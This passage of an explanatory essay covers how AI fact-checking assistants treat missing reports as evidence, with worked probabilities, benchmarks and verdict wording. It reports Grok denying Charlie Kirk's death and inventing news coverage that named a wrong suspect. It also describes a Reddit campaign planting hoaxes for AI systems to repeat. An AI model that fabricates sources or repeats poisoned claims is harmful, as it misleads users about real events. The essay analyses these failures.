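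Even with the right page in the prompt, Qwen3-8B accepted the outdated club 8 out of 49 times. To find out why, Walters and colleagues examined the internal states of three of the models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the previous layer's result, and the last one determines the next word. Two techniques, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, translate the state at an intermediate layer into a ranking of possible next words, which shows roughly which answer the model favours at that point.

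The researchers gave each model a short list of facts about a player, including the old club, and asked which club the player was with now. They did this with and without the player's current Wikipedia page and compared how the old and current clubs ranked at each layer.

When Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the new club became more likely than the old one in the upper layers and remained so. When it answered wrongly, the new club was more likely at first, but the old one became more likely in the final layers. The smaller gpt-oss model showed the same reversal. In Gemma's failures, the old club was more likely throughout. The page still raised the new club's likelihood in the failed cases, but it lowered the old club's likelihood far less than in the correct cases, and in Gemma not at all.

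So a model can take in a report and still give the answer it would have given without it. The experiment doesn't show how much of this comes from training, because the prompt also stated the old club. The researchers didn't alter the layers to test what causes the reversal. In a separate test, repeating the whole question after each opened page fixed 41 of 157 failed checks, which suggests that some models lose track of the question.

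In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reject accurate evidence because they had already judged a claim false. They took true claims from Wikipedia's current events pages about events in 2024 and 2025 that fell after the training cutoffs of all seven models tested. They had each model judge the claims without evidence, then showed it an accurate source for the claims it had judged wrongly. Phi-4 still got 75% of these claims wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash 74%, GPT-4o-mini 44% and DeepSeek-V3 43%, but Llama 3 8B got only 3% wrong.

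Accepting nearly all evidence is also a problem, because some evidence is false. In a second test, on older claims, the researchers altered the evidence so that it contradicted the truth. Llama 3 8B then gave up about 70% of the correct answers it had previously given every time, while DeepSeek-V3 gave up 28%. Sun and colleagues therefore score a model by how often accurate evidence corrects it minus how often false evidence misleads it. Only DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above zero in this test. The tested models are older and mostly small, and Llama 3 70B did much better than the 8B version, so the best current assistants probably do better too.

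The effect on d can still be large. In the last link of the chain, the assistant must read a report and recognise it as one. If an assistant that finds the ferry story hard to believe dismisses 44% of accurate reports, that link is at most 0.56, and d drops from 0.72 to about 0.43. If the assistant then finds no report it accepts, it should still give the claim a probability of about 13%. The danger is greatest for true events that sound absurd, because the assistant is most inclined to explain away reports of them.

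### The control search

All of these values of d hold only if the search tool can reach Indonesian news. The provider may index few Indonesian sites, the main newspapers may block the assistant's crawler, or the tool may be returning stored pages from last month. To the assistant, any of these failures would look the same as a night when no ferry sank.

Laboratories deal with the same problem by running a positive control. A chemist who tests a drink for poison also tests a sample known to contain the poison. If the test finds no poison in that sample, its negative result for the drink is worthless. An assistant can run a similar control by searching for a comparable event that it knows is real, using the same tool and method. For the ferry, a suitable control would be another accident of similar size in eastern Indonesia within the past day or so.

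Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tool can't reach Indonesian news, in which case d is zero, and that a working tool would find the control event 90% of the time. If the control search fails, the chance that the tool can't reach the news rises from 10% to about 53%:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.53.

If the control search fails, d for the ferry is about 0.47 × 0.72, or 0.34, and the empty result leaves the claim with about a 15% chance of being true instead of 7%. If the control search succeeds, the tool evidently works and d is 0.72. A single control search can therefore stop an assistant from treating an empty result as much stronger evidence than it is.

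The control event should be about as prominent and as recent as the claimed one. A plane crash that made headlines around the world will turn up even if the tool is useless for local news, and so will an accident from last year even if the index is two days behind. The assistant also has to know about the control event from a source other than the search it is testing, such as the rescue agency's own list of operations. If it learned of the event from a newspaper, the control tests only the later steps, from indexing to reading. A successful control search in a region under a communications blackout doesn't show whether reports are getting out.

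### Why five queries are not five searches

An assistant that finds nothing will often rephrase its query and try again. This helps if the first query was badly worded, but each further attempt adds less. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the index holds a report of a true event, and each query has an 80% chance of retrieving the report if it is there. One query then finds the report 56% of the time. Three differently worded queries could raise this to 69%, but no number of queries can raise it above 70%, because the index has no report the other 30% of the time.

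An assistant that treated the three queries as independent would calculate d as 1 − 0.44³, or 91%. It would lower a claim's probability from 20% to about 2%, instead of to about 7%, the correct figure. *Retrieved but Not Read* has an extreme case of dependent searches. Models could search up to five times for each fact, but every search returned the same ten results whatever the query, so searching again could add nothing.

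Checking a different source is more useful than searching the same index again. A second search engine may have indexed a newspaper that the first one missed. If the claim is about a ship sinking, the rescue agency's website may list it before any search engine has indexed a report.

Waiting also helps, and how long to wait depends on the sources listed in the second step. If the rescue agency usually posts within a few hours and the Sulawesi newspapers by the next morning, one search then is far more useful than ten tonight.

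### The killing of Charlie Kirk

After a gunman shot Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025, people turned to assistants that reply to posts on X, including Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reproduces Grok's answers. Shortly after video of the shooting began to spread, a user asked whether Kirk could have survived. Grok replied that he "takes the roast in stride with a laugh". When other users objected, it called the video a "meme edit" with effects added for comedy and said that Kirk was "fine and active as ever".

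Grok had material to draw on in those first hours, since videos and news reports of the shooting were already online. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) reports that Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed several of the videos and found no sign of manipulation. Before anyone had confirmed the death, an assistant could have said that Kirk had apparently been shot and that his condition was unknown. Doubts about the video would not have justified saying that he was unharmed.

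Engadget found another reply in which Grok acknowledged that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, but still called this a satirical meme. Grok had found the reports and explained them away, much as the models in the study by Sun and colleagues did.

Grok later told some users that Kirk was dead. On Thursday morning, according to Futurism, it reversed itself again and wrote that "no credible reports confirm his death" and that Fox, CNN and the New York Times "show no such event". This argument from silence was good in form, since all three outlets would certainly have reported it if Kirk had been killed the day before. But its premise was false, because all three had reported his death.

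NewsGuard found that Perplexity's account on X also wrote that day that Kirk was "still alive". According to CBS News, the account called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on the death was fabricated. A Perplexity spokesperson said the account lacked improvements the company had made to its technology.

Grok had made the same mistake five months earlier. According to the radio station 92.9 NIN, after the actor Val Kilmer died on 1 April 2025, Grok wrote that "no major news outlets confirm his death", although the New York Times had reported it. An assistant should say that an outlet has not reported an event only if it has searched that outlet for that event since the event supposedly happened. Otherwise, it is only stating what it expects the outlet to contain. A control search would help here too. If the assistant can't find anything else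 the New York Times published that morning, it shouldn't say what the paper left out.

Grok also invented coverage. It told a user that CNN, the New York Times and Fox News had identified the gunman as Michael Mallinson, a registered Democrat from Utah. None of the three had named Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who had been in Toronto. Futurism, citing the New York Times, traces the name to an account posing as a Fox affiliate in Reno. Grok made this error within about a day of denying that other, real reports existed.

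### A false death, and reports that only look independent

Nine months later, an assistant made the opposite error. On 25 June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo gave AI-generated answers falsely stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President JD Vance, and that Vance had died of it too. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes this partly to poor aggregation of sources and partly to a campaign on Reddit. Members of the forum r/poisonai invent stories in the hope that AI models will repeat them, and one of their favourites was that Vance had died of rabies.

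Reasoning from silence would have prevented this mistake. The assistant found something but did not consider who else should have been reporting it. If a sitting president and vice president had both died, news agencies around the world would have reported it within the hour. Suppose, generously, that the claim started at a probability of 20% and that the posts tripled its odds, from 0.25 to 0.75. If d for the news agencies was 0.99 and f was 0.05, their silence would multiply those odds by 0.01/0.95, leaving a probability below 1%. The second step of the procedure, naming the sources that would carry the story, is therefore as useful when a search finds a report as when it finds nothing.

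A single altered page can mislead people, just as a campaign can. On 12 August 2026, Google Search wrongly stated that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had died that day. Android Authority (2026) traced the error to what appeared to be a vandalised Wikipedia page. In the first few minutes, the lack of other reports would have been weak evidence against the claim, but an assistant could have checked whether the page cited any report of the death.

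Requiring several reports before believing a claim like these works only if the reports are independent, and many are not. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample left out many of the originals. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with a common owner, or syndication.

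Researchers tested whether language models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They used false claims about invented people, so the models had only the reports to rely on. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. Phi4 accepted 21% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after one report, so copies could not raise its rate much. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently.

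Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one agency story made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected the true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, since it had accepted claims 64% of the time when given a single report without a note.

Removing the copies before the model saw them worked better. In simulations of a model learning from a stream of news, Metales and colleagues showed the judging model only the earliest report from each group of copies. The model then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied false claims and, on average, at most 4.2 points fewer of the true ones.

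The method depends on recognising copies. A detector that compared wording missed all 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Checking whether a later article contained any new names, dates or figures caught 91% of those rewrites. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. Neither check can detect two outlets that agree on the same lie and write it up separately. An assistant that finds three reports of a sinking should therefore check where each one got its information. If all three credit the same post, they count as one report, and the rescue agency's silence may still outweigh it.

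## Choosing between false, unverified and probably false

An assistant that has searched for a viral claim and found nothing can roughly estimate how likely the claim is to be true, but it still has to give the user a verdict. Suppose there is a 7% chance that a ferry sank off Sulawesi last night. The assistant could say that no ferry sank, that one probably didn't sink, or that the evidence doesn't settle it. One policy is to stay neutral about anything the assistant can't check. A stricter policy forbids treating missing evidence as refutation. A third lets the assistant judge, in each case, how strongly the lack of evidence counts against the claim.

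### Neutrality

Neutrality suits an assistant that cannot search. Its detection probability, d, is zero for events after its cutoff, so it could only base a denial on its sense of what is likely, which may be out of date. ChatGPT and Perplexity would not have wrongly denied Nicolás Maduro's capture if they had said they couldn't tell. The rule is also easy to apply, because the assistant only needs to know its cutoff and when the event supposedly happened.

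Anthropic has used versions of this rule since at least 15 October 2025, the date of its first system prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5. In that prompt, Anthropic told Claude to neither agree with nor deny any claim about events after January 2025, because it "can't know either way". Anthropic softened the next version to say that Claude "often" can't know, and added that Claude avoids agreeing or denying because it can't verify such claims with search turned off. Anthropic kept this wording in the Haiku prompt of 9 November 2026.

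Anthropic's rule for newer models is worded more firmly but covers fewer claims. Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after its cutoff that it can't verify without search. Apart from the cutoff date, the sentence is the same in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which has a version from 9 November. Read literally, the 2025 rule covered even claims that Claude could settle by arithmetic, whereas the current one lets Claude answer when it doesn't need search. The Fable 5.1 prompt adds that when Claude has no real basis for a specific fact, it should say it doesn't know rather than guess.

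For one event in its own history, Anthropic tells Claude what happened instead of relying on it to stay neutral. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access to both three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. A model whose knowledge ends in May could easily take this story for a hoax. The November prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 therefore include a notice with the dates, and Anthropic specifies that Claude confirms the events if asked and "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Claude should also look for newer information when it can search. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks these prompts, describes the notice as a way to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers about the export controls. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 has no such notice, presumably because that model's knowledge runs to the end of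 June. Notices like this work for questions the company can foresee, but they can't cover every surprising event.

Neutrality works badly for some claims. Suppose a user asks whether a large asteroid hit the Moon last month, and an assistant without search replies that it can neither confirm nor deny this. The user could reasonably conclude that the question is open. But an asteroid about 60 metres across hits the Moon about once in 5,000 years, so the chance of one hitting in any given month is about one in 60,000. Suppose people would certainly post about a real impact, and that there is a 10% chance of someone starting such a rumour in a month without one. Given a post, the chance that the impact happened is then about one in 6,000.

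The assistant can therefore say that the claim is almost certainly false, even though the event would have happened after its training cutoff, because the rate at which asteroids hit the Moon has not changed since then. It should add that small meteoroids strike the Moon all the time and that telescopes record the flashes, because the post may be exaggerating one of these impacts. If the assistant can search and finds no reports, it has even better grounds, because observatories around the world would have reported a large impact within the month. With d at 0.99 and the false-report probability, f, at 0.05, finding no reports lowers the probability that the claim is true to about one in 570,000.

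Anthropic's rule may or may not allow this answer without a search. One could argue that "almost certainly false" is a denial, or that Claude has checked the claim against astronomy it already knows. Developers who adopt neutrality should state explicitly that the assistant may still reject a claim whose improbability doesn't depend on recent events.

### Never treating silence as refutation

A blanket ban on reasoning from absence of evidence is stricter, because it still applies after the assistant has searched. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used one to check encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared claims from the articles with Wikipedia or selected websites and labelled each claim supported, refuted or insufficient. It could choose "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly contradicted the claim. For example, the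 claim that a school was founded in 1920 is refuted if the evidence gives the year as 1850, but labelled "insufficient" if the evidence shows only that the school is in Paris.

Saeed and Razniewski explain that, without this rule, a naive judge treats evidence that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against it, and so counts too many claims as false. For articles by GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, their judge rated 68.4% of claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as having insufficient evidence. If it had counted every insufficient claim as refuted, the share of false claims would have risen from 1.2% to almost 32%.

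They backed up the instruction with software that changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contained phrases such as "does not mention". This affected 2.3% of the initial refutations. Even so, "refuted" remained the least reliable label. A human annotator agreed with 82% of the refutations based on Wikipedia, compared with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts.

The ban makes sense for this task. A Wikipedia article leaves out most of the true facts about its subject, so d is low for nearly every claim, and a small model would probably be bad at spotting the exceptions. Software can also enforce the ban by searching for a few phrases, which is much easier than checking whether a model has estimated d correctly. But the prompt's justification for the ban, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is false as a general principle, as Stephens showed.

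A ban on reasoning from absence of evidence can make an assistant too slow to reject a viral hoax. If a post says that a capital city has been destroyed, newspapers won't report that the city is still there. The assistant could look for something incompatible with the claim, such as a football match played in the city last night, and this is worth doing under any policy because users can easily check it. But if a post says that a gunman killed three people in a shopping centre yesterday, neither the centre's opening hours nor an ordinary day's local news contradicts it. The assistant would have to answer "unverified" until the police or a fact-checker denied the story, however many local reporters would have covered a real shooting.

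### Graded judgement

Under graded judgement, the assistant treats a lack of reports as evidence against a claim to the extent that it would expect reports if the claim were true. It can therefore answer "no" to the claim that the capital was destroyed and "I can't tell" to the claim that the minister resigned twenty minutes ago. But the assistant has to estimate d, and a bad estimate can lead to a confident wrong verdict.

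Suppose a post says that soldiers killed 200 villagers yesterday in a region where the government has cut phone and internet connections. With a prior of 20% and a d of 0.3, the claim still has a 16% chance of being true after an empty search, so the assistant should answer "unverified". An assistant that overlooks the blackout and assumes a d of 0.95 would get 1.3% and might tell the user that the massacre did not happen. The blanket ban would prevent this mistake without requiring an estimate.

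The prior matters here too. If soldiers in the same war have already carried out several documented massacres, a prior of 50% may be more reasonable than 20%. The claim would then still have a 24% chance of being true after a month, with d at 0.7. That chance would fall below 5% only if d were above 0.95, compared with 0.80 for a prior of 20%. An assistant would probably struggle to justify so high a figure while the region is cut off.

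Developers can reduce the risk by making the assistant name the likely sources of a report, such as satellite images or refugees crossing a border, before it treats a lack of reports as evidence. If those sources usually take weeks to emerge, the assistant has no basis for a high d on the second day.

The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, also leave a good deal to the model's judgement. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness is a default that only explicit instructions can override, and that trust in more autonomous systems will depend on skills that include communicating uncertainty well.

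OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since August. The 18 August revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Both changes matter for outdated information, since a model with an old cutoff may treat a true premise, such as Maduro's capture, as false. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the current version, dated 29 October, gives clearer guidance on topics including five core values, human intent and oversight, and drops most of the detailed guidance on style.

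The first version of the Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That ranking is sensible, but an assistant also needs to know how much worse one outcome is than another to decide when to risk a plain "no".

### Putting a cost on each mistake

Suppose a wrongful dismissal costs 20 and answering "unverified" costs 1, because it leaves the user without an answer. Correctly answering "false" costs nothing. If p is the probability that the claim is true, "false" has an expected cost of 20p, so it is the better answer when

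20p < 1, or p < 5%.

The report of an airport fire had a 1.3% chance of being true after a search found nothing. Answering "false" has an expected loss of 0.26, so the assistant should give that answer. The report of a ferry sinking had a 7% chance, which raises the expected loss to 1.4, so "unverified" is better. In general, the assistant should answer "false" when the chance that a claim is true is lower than the loss from answering "unverified" divided by the loss from dismissing a true claim.

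The assistant should include its doubts about its search in p. If there is a 10% chance that the search tool is broken and would find nothing regardless, the probability of the airport fire is about 3.7% instead of 1.3%, and "false" is still the better answer. If that chance is 20%, the probability of the fire is about 5.9%, and the assistant should no longer say "false". A control search is worthwhile in such cases because it can change the verdict.

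"Probably false" is a useful verdict between "false" and "unverified". It does less damage than "false" when the claim is true, because more users will keep looking, and it is more helpful than "unverified" when the claim is false. Suppose its penalty is 8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The table gives the expected penalty for each answer for three of the claims discussed so far.

| Claim | Chance that it is true | "False" | "Probably false" | "Unverified" | Best answer |
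|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire closed a major airport yesterday | 1.3% | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1 | False |
| A ferry sank off Sulawesi last night | 7% | 1.40 | 0.84 | 1 | Probably false |
| Soldiers killed villagers behind a blackout yesterday | 16% | 3.20 | 1.53 | 1 | Unverified |

With these penalties, "false" is the best verdict when a claim has less than about a 2.4% chance of being true, "probably false" is best from there to about 9%, and "unverified" is best above that. Adding "probably false" makes the assistant say "false" less often, because the middle verdict is better for claims between 2.4% and 5%. The penalties are invented, and a developer would have to choose them with the product's users in mind.

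The threshold for "false" should be much lower for an evacuation warning. Suppose a post says that the dam above a town is failing and everyone must leave. If the assistant wrongly dismisses it, people may drown, a harm we can score as 1,000. "Unverified" also does more harm than usual, say 5, because it may frighten people and send them onto the roads for nothing. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. With these scores, the threshold is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Even if the warning has only a 1.3% chance of being true, the assistant shouldn't say that it is false. It should tell the user how to reach the emergency services and suggest that anyone below the dam move to higher ground while they check.

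A defamatory rumour can raise the threshold. If a post says that the police have arrested a named teacher for abusing pupils, answering "unverified" leaves an innocent person under suspicion. If that harm is rated 4 and the harm of wrongly answering "false" is still rated 20, the threshold rises to 20%. But the teacher may be guilty, and a parent who believes a wrong "false" may leave a child at risk. If that risk raises the harm of a wrong "false" to 80, the threshold returns to 5%.

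A threshold of 20% would also be hard to defend to users, because the assistant would flatly deny some rumours that had nearly a one in five chance of being true. It can protect the teacher more honestly by saying that it found no evidence of an arrest, that an anonymous post is no reason to believe such an accusation, and that repeating it could do serious harm.

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem since the 1950s. Richard Rudner held that scientists must be surer of a hypothesis before accepting it if a mistake would be more serious. For example, we demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, since one hypothesis can matter to many different decisions. Jeffrey's view is favoured by the fact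 that an assistant seldom knows what the user will do with its verdict. But a user who asks whether to leave town needs more than a probability.

A reasonable compromise is to let high stakes make the assistant more reluctant to say "false", but never more willing. "False" would then mean that a claim has less than a 5% chance of being true, whatever its topic. The assistant would address any other consequences in its advice.

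### How verdicts change what readers believe

These harms depend on how people react to a verdict, which researchers have begun to measure. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied people who asked Grok and Perplexity to check posts on X. They also ran an experiment, in which the assistants' fact-checks improved the accuracy of readers' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when readers knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reactions differed by political party.

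In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked about two thousand Americans to judge forty political headlines, half of them true, and showed some participants ChatGPT's verdict beside each one. ChatGPT correctly called about 90% of the false headlines false, but it recognised only about 15% of the true ones. It was unsure about most of the other true headlines and called some of them false. Its verdicts did not make participants significantly better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did.

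The effects of individual verdicts are more informative than the average. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, participants' belief in it fell by about 13 percentage points. When its verdict on a false headline was uncertain, belief in it rose by about 9 points. The second figure comes from very few headlines, because the model seldom gave uncertain verdicts on false ones. The model was also old and lacked search, and current assistants would label far more of the true headlines correctly.

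Still, the experiment suggests that "unverified" can do more harm than leaving the user without an answer. Some readers may take an assistant's uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true, so a neutral answer about the asteroid could make a few people more inclined to believe in it. Assistants therefore have a reason to say "false" when the evidence supports it, and to explain "unverified" when it doesn't.

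Older research on warning labels suggests that direct wording works somewhat better. Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, showed people false headlines with no label, a "Disputed" label or a "Rated false" label. Without a label, 29% thought the headlines were accurate, compared with 19% with "Disputed" and 16% with "Rated false". A general warning about misleading articles also reduced belief in true headlines in the study. An assistant that ends every answer with a reminder about misinformation could have the same effect.

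Whether the assistant expresses uncertainty in the first person also seems to matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The study concerned medicine, but it suggests that "I found no report" may make people think harder than "there are no reports".

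### What to tell the user

"This did not happen" is a statement about the world. It is the clearest answer for someone frightened by a hoax, and the assistant should use it when the claim is unlikely enough to be true. If someone asks whether a capital city has been destroyed, the assistant should answer the question before describing any searches it ran.

"There are no credible reports" is a claim about every credible source, even though it sounds more cautious, and the assistant has searched only some of them. Many users will also take it as a polite way of saying the viral claim is false. The statement can become outdated, and its wording doesn't show when it was made. If the assistant says it at three o'clock and a news agency confirms the event at four, a screenshot of the answer can keep circulating as a denial.

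"I found none in these sources as of this hour" is accurate even if the event turns out to be real, as long as the assistant searched those sources. The user can see which sources it left out and when to look again. But someone who reads that the assistant found no report of a massacre may not realise that it is too early to expect one. The assistant should also say whether it would have expected a report by now.

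People interpret words like "probably" very differently. One reader may take "probably false" to mean a 40% chance that the claim is true, and another 5%. A figure of 7% would be clearer but would suggest more precision than a guess at d can support. An assistant can say "I'd be surprised if this were true" or, if its developer has measured how often such verdicts are right, "fewer than one in ten claims like this turn out to be true".

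The answers in the table follow this advice. They are short, partly because a user who has to read five caveats may miss the verdict. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic likewise asks Claude to keep caveats brief and devote most of a response to the main answer.

| Verdict | Situation | Model answer |
|---|---|---|
| False | Fire supposedly closed a major airport yesterday; the search worked | "No, a fire did not close the airport yesterday. National news would have covered it within hours, and I found nothing from the airport, the aviation authority or the main news agencies." |
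| Probably false | A ferry supposedly sank last night; the assistant searched local sources | "Probably not. As of 10 a.m. in Sulawesi, I found no report from the rescue agency, Antara or the local newspapers, and I would expect one by now. A late report is still possible, so check the agency's website this evening." |
| Unverified, after a search | A massacre supposedly took place yesterday behind a blackout | "I can't tell whether this happened. I found no report as of 3 p.m. UTC, but phone and internet connections there are down, so I wouldn't expect one yet even if it's true. Satellite images or accounts from people who have fled may settle it later." |
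| Unverified, without search | A minister supposedly resigned twenty minutes ago | "I can't check this, because search is off and my information ends in May 2026. The fact that I haven't heard of it isn't evidence either way. Try the government's website or a national broadcaster." |

If the user asks about the ferry again that evening, the assistant should run a new search instead of repeating its morning answer. If the rescue agency has since confirmed the sinking, the assistant should begin with the correction: "A ferry did sink. I told you this morning that it probably hadn't, and that was wrong."

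## How to test whether an assistant reads silence correctly

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 1,000 viral claims, 900 of them false. A program that answers "false" every time scores 90%, although it dismisses all 100 true claims. An assistant that correctly judges 85% of the true claims and 85% of the false ones scores 85%. A developer who looks only at the overall score would choose the program.

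A developer can avoid this base-rate trap by reporting the scores for true and false claims separately, or by averaging the two. The program then gets 0% on true claims and 100% on false ones, for an average of 50%, while the assistant averages 85%.

Real systems can score lower than a rule that gives every claim the same verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments in which a small language model judged 100 claims with the help of archived web pages. The model got 50 right in one and 39 in the other, while answering "refuted" every time would have got 66 and 60 right.

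### Did older models really judge newer claims better?

Base rates might also explain why some models judge claims from after their training cutoffs more accurately than earlier ones, when one would expect the opposite. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models without search on 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checkers had already rated. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". When GPT-3.5 gave a verdict, it was right 66% of the time on claims from before its cutoff and 80% of the time on later ones. GPT-4o improved from 73% to 80%, and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models from 63% to 69%. The larger Llama stayed at around 55%.

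A change in the mix of claims could produce such a rise without any change in skill. Suppose a model recognises 90% of false claims but only 30% of true ones. If 60% of the older claims and 83% of the newer ones are false, its scores are

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 66%, and 0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.30 ≈ 80%,

which are GPT-3.5's scores.

The share of false claims may have changed between the two periods, because the claims up to 2020 came from an existing research collection and the later ones came from a feed of published fact-checks. GPT-3.5's cutoff was September 2021, so comparing its scores before and after that date largely means comparing the two collections. But the paper doesn't give the share of false claims in either period, or the score for always answering "false". It also cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT did better on true political claims than on false ones. If GPT-3.5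 did the same here, a larger share of false claims would have lowered its score. A change in the share of false claims is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the difference in scores. The dataset is public, so anyone could test this by scoring true and false claims separately for each period.

Saju and colleagues suggest other explanations. Companies may have continued to train their models on newer data, some later claims may concern older events, and models may judge claims by their wording. In a follow-up with claims from August 2024 to February 2025, they separated claims about events after the cutoff from the rest. GPT-4o got 84% of these right and 82% of the others, so older events probably don't explain the result. But it gave a verdict on only 917 of the 1,970 claims about newer events, and may have skipped the hardest. On RealFactBench, GPT-4o did no better than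 guessing on claims from 2025.

### Changing only the completeness of the record

One way to test this is to ask each question twice, changing the evidence so that the correct answer differs. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) does this with CROWN-QA, a benchmark published in August 2026. In one example, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The model sees three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The correct answer is "no" when the titles come from the conference's "master index", but "unknown" when the same titles come from its "highlights digest".

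The benchmark measures two errors. Over-closure is answering "no" when the record doesn't cover everything the question asks about. Under-closure is answering "unknown" when the record does cover it and the item isn't there. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer gets no credit.

The main part has 2,500 pairs on invented student records, grant rules, drug warnings, legal rules and catalogues. In half the pairs, the incomplete version is a partial record. In the other half, it is a complete record of something narrower, such as the papers from a conference's main track when the question covers all tracks.

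Min and colleagues tested three models with seven prompts. The simplest prompt asked whether the missing item justified a "no", without explaining when it would. The table gives the over-closure rate followed by the under-closure rate, in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule: answer "no" only if the record is complete for the question | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
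| Rule, plus step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, plus "unknown" when in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, then a review of the first answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Describe what the question asks and what the record covers | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| The same descriptions, plus reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

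Without the rule, all three models made more over-closure errors than under-closure errors, and Gemma answered "no" to nearly everything. Stating the rule and asking for reasoning raised the share of pairs that Haiku got right from 48% to 80%, and Gemma's from 23% to 71%. Other prompts mostly reduced one type of error but increased the other. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt halved its over-closure rate but more than doubled its under-closure rate. Asking for a review made Qwen much more cautious and Gemma less cautious. Developers therefore can't assume a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

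The models had most trouble when only the type of record indicated that it was partial, as with a "highlights digest" or an "activity feed". With the rule and reasoning, Haiku got every pair right when the text stated whether the record was complete, but only 15% when it had to infer this from the type. Qwen had the best result on these implicitly partial records, recognising 58% of them after reviewing its answers. But it then got only 54% of the matching complete records right, so it was doing little better than guessing.

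This is the weakness that matters most for viral claims, because a page of search results is an implicitly partial record, with no list of the newspapers that the search engine failed to index. When models had to describe a record's coverage before answering, the first error in their wrong answers was most often in that description (50% of wrong answers for Qwen, 45% for Haiku and 72% for Gemma). An assistant that makes the same mistake about a web search will overestimate the detection probability, d.

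Models did better on pairs where the record covered too narrow a subject than on pairs where the record was partial. Without the rule, Haiku got 69% of the narrow-subject pairs right, compared with 26% of the partial-record pairs.

Min and colleagues then used real documents, in 533 sets of three. For research papers, the model was given the complete title lists of two collections, the complete list of only one, or a selection of titles from both. With the rule and reasoning, Haiku was right 100% of the time with both complete lists and 98% with only one, but only 28% with a selection. With selections, Gemma was right 3% of the time and Qwen 67%.

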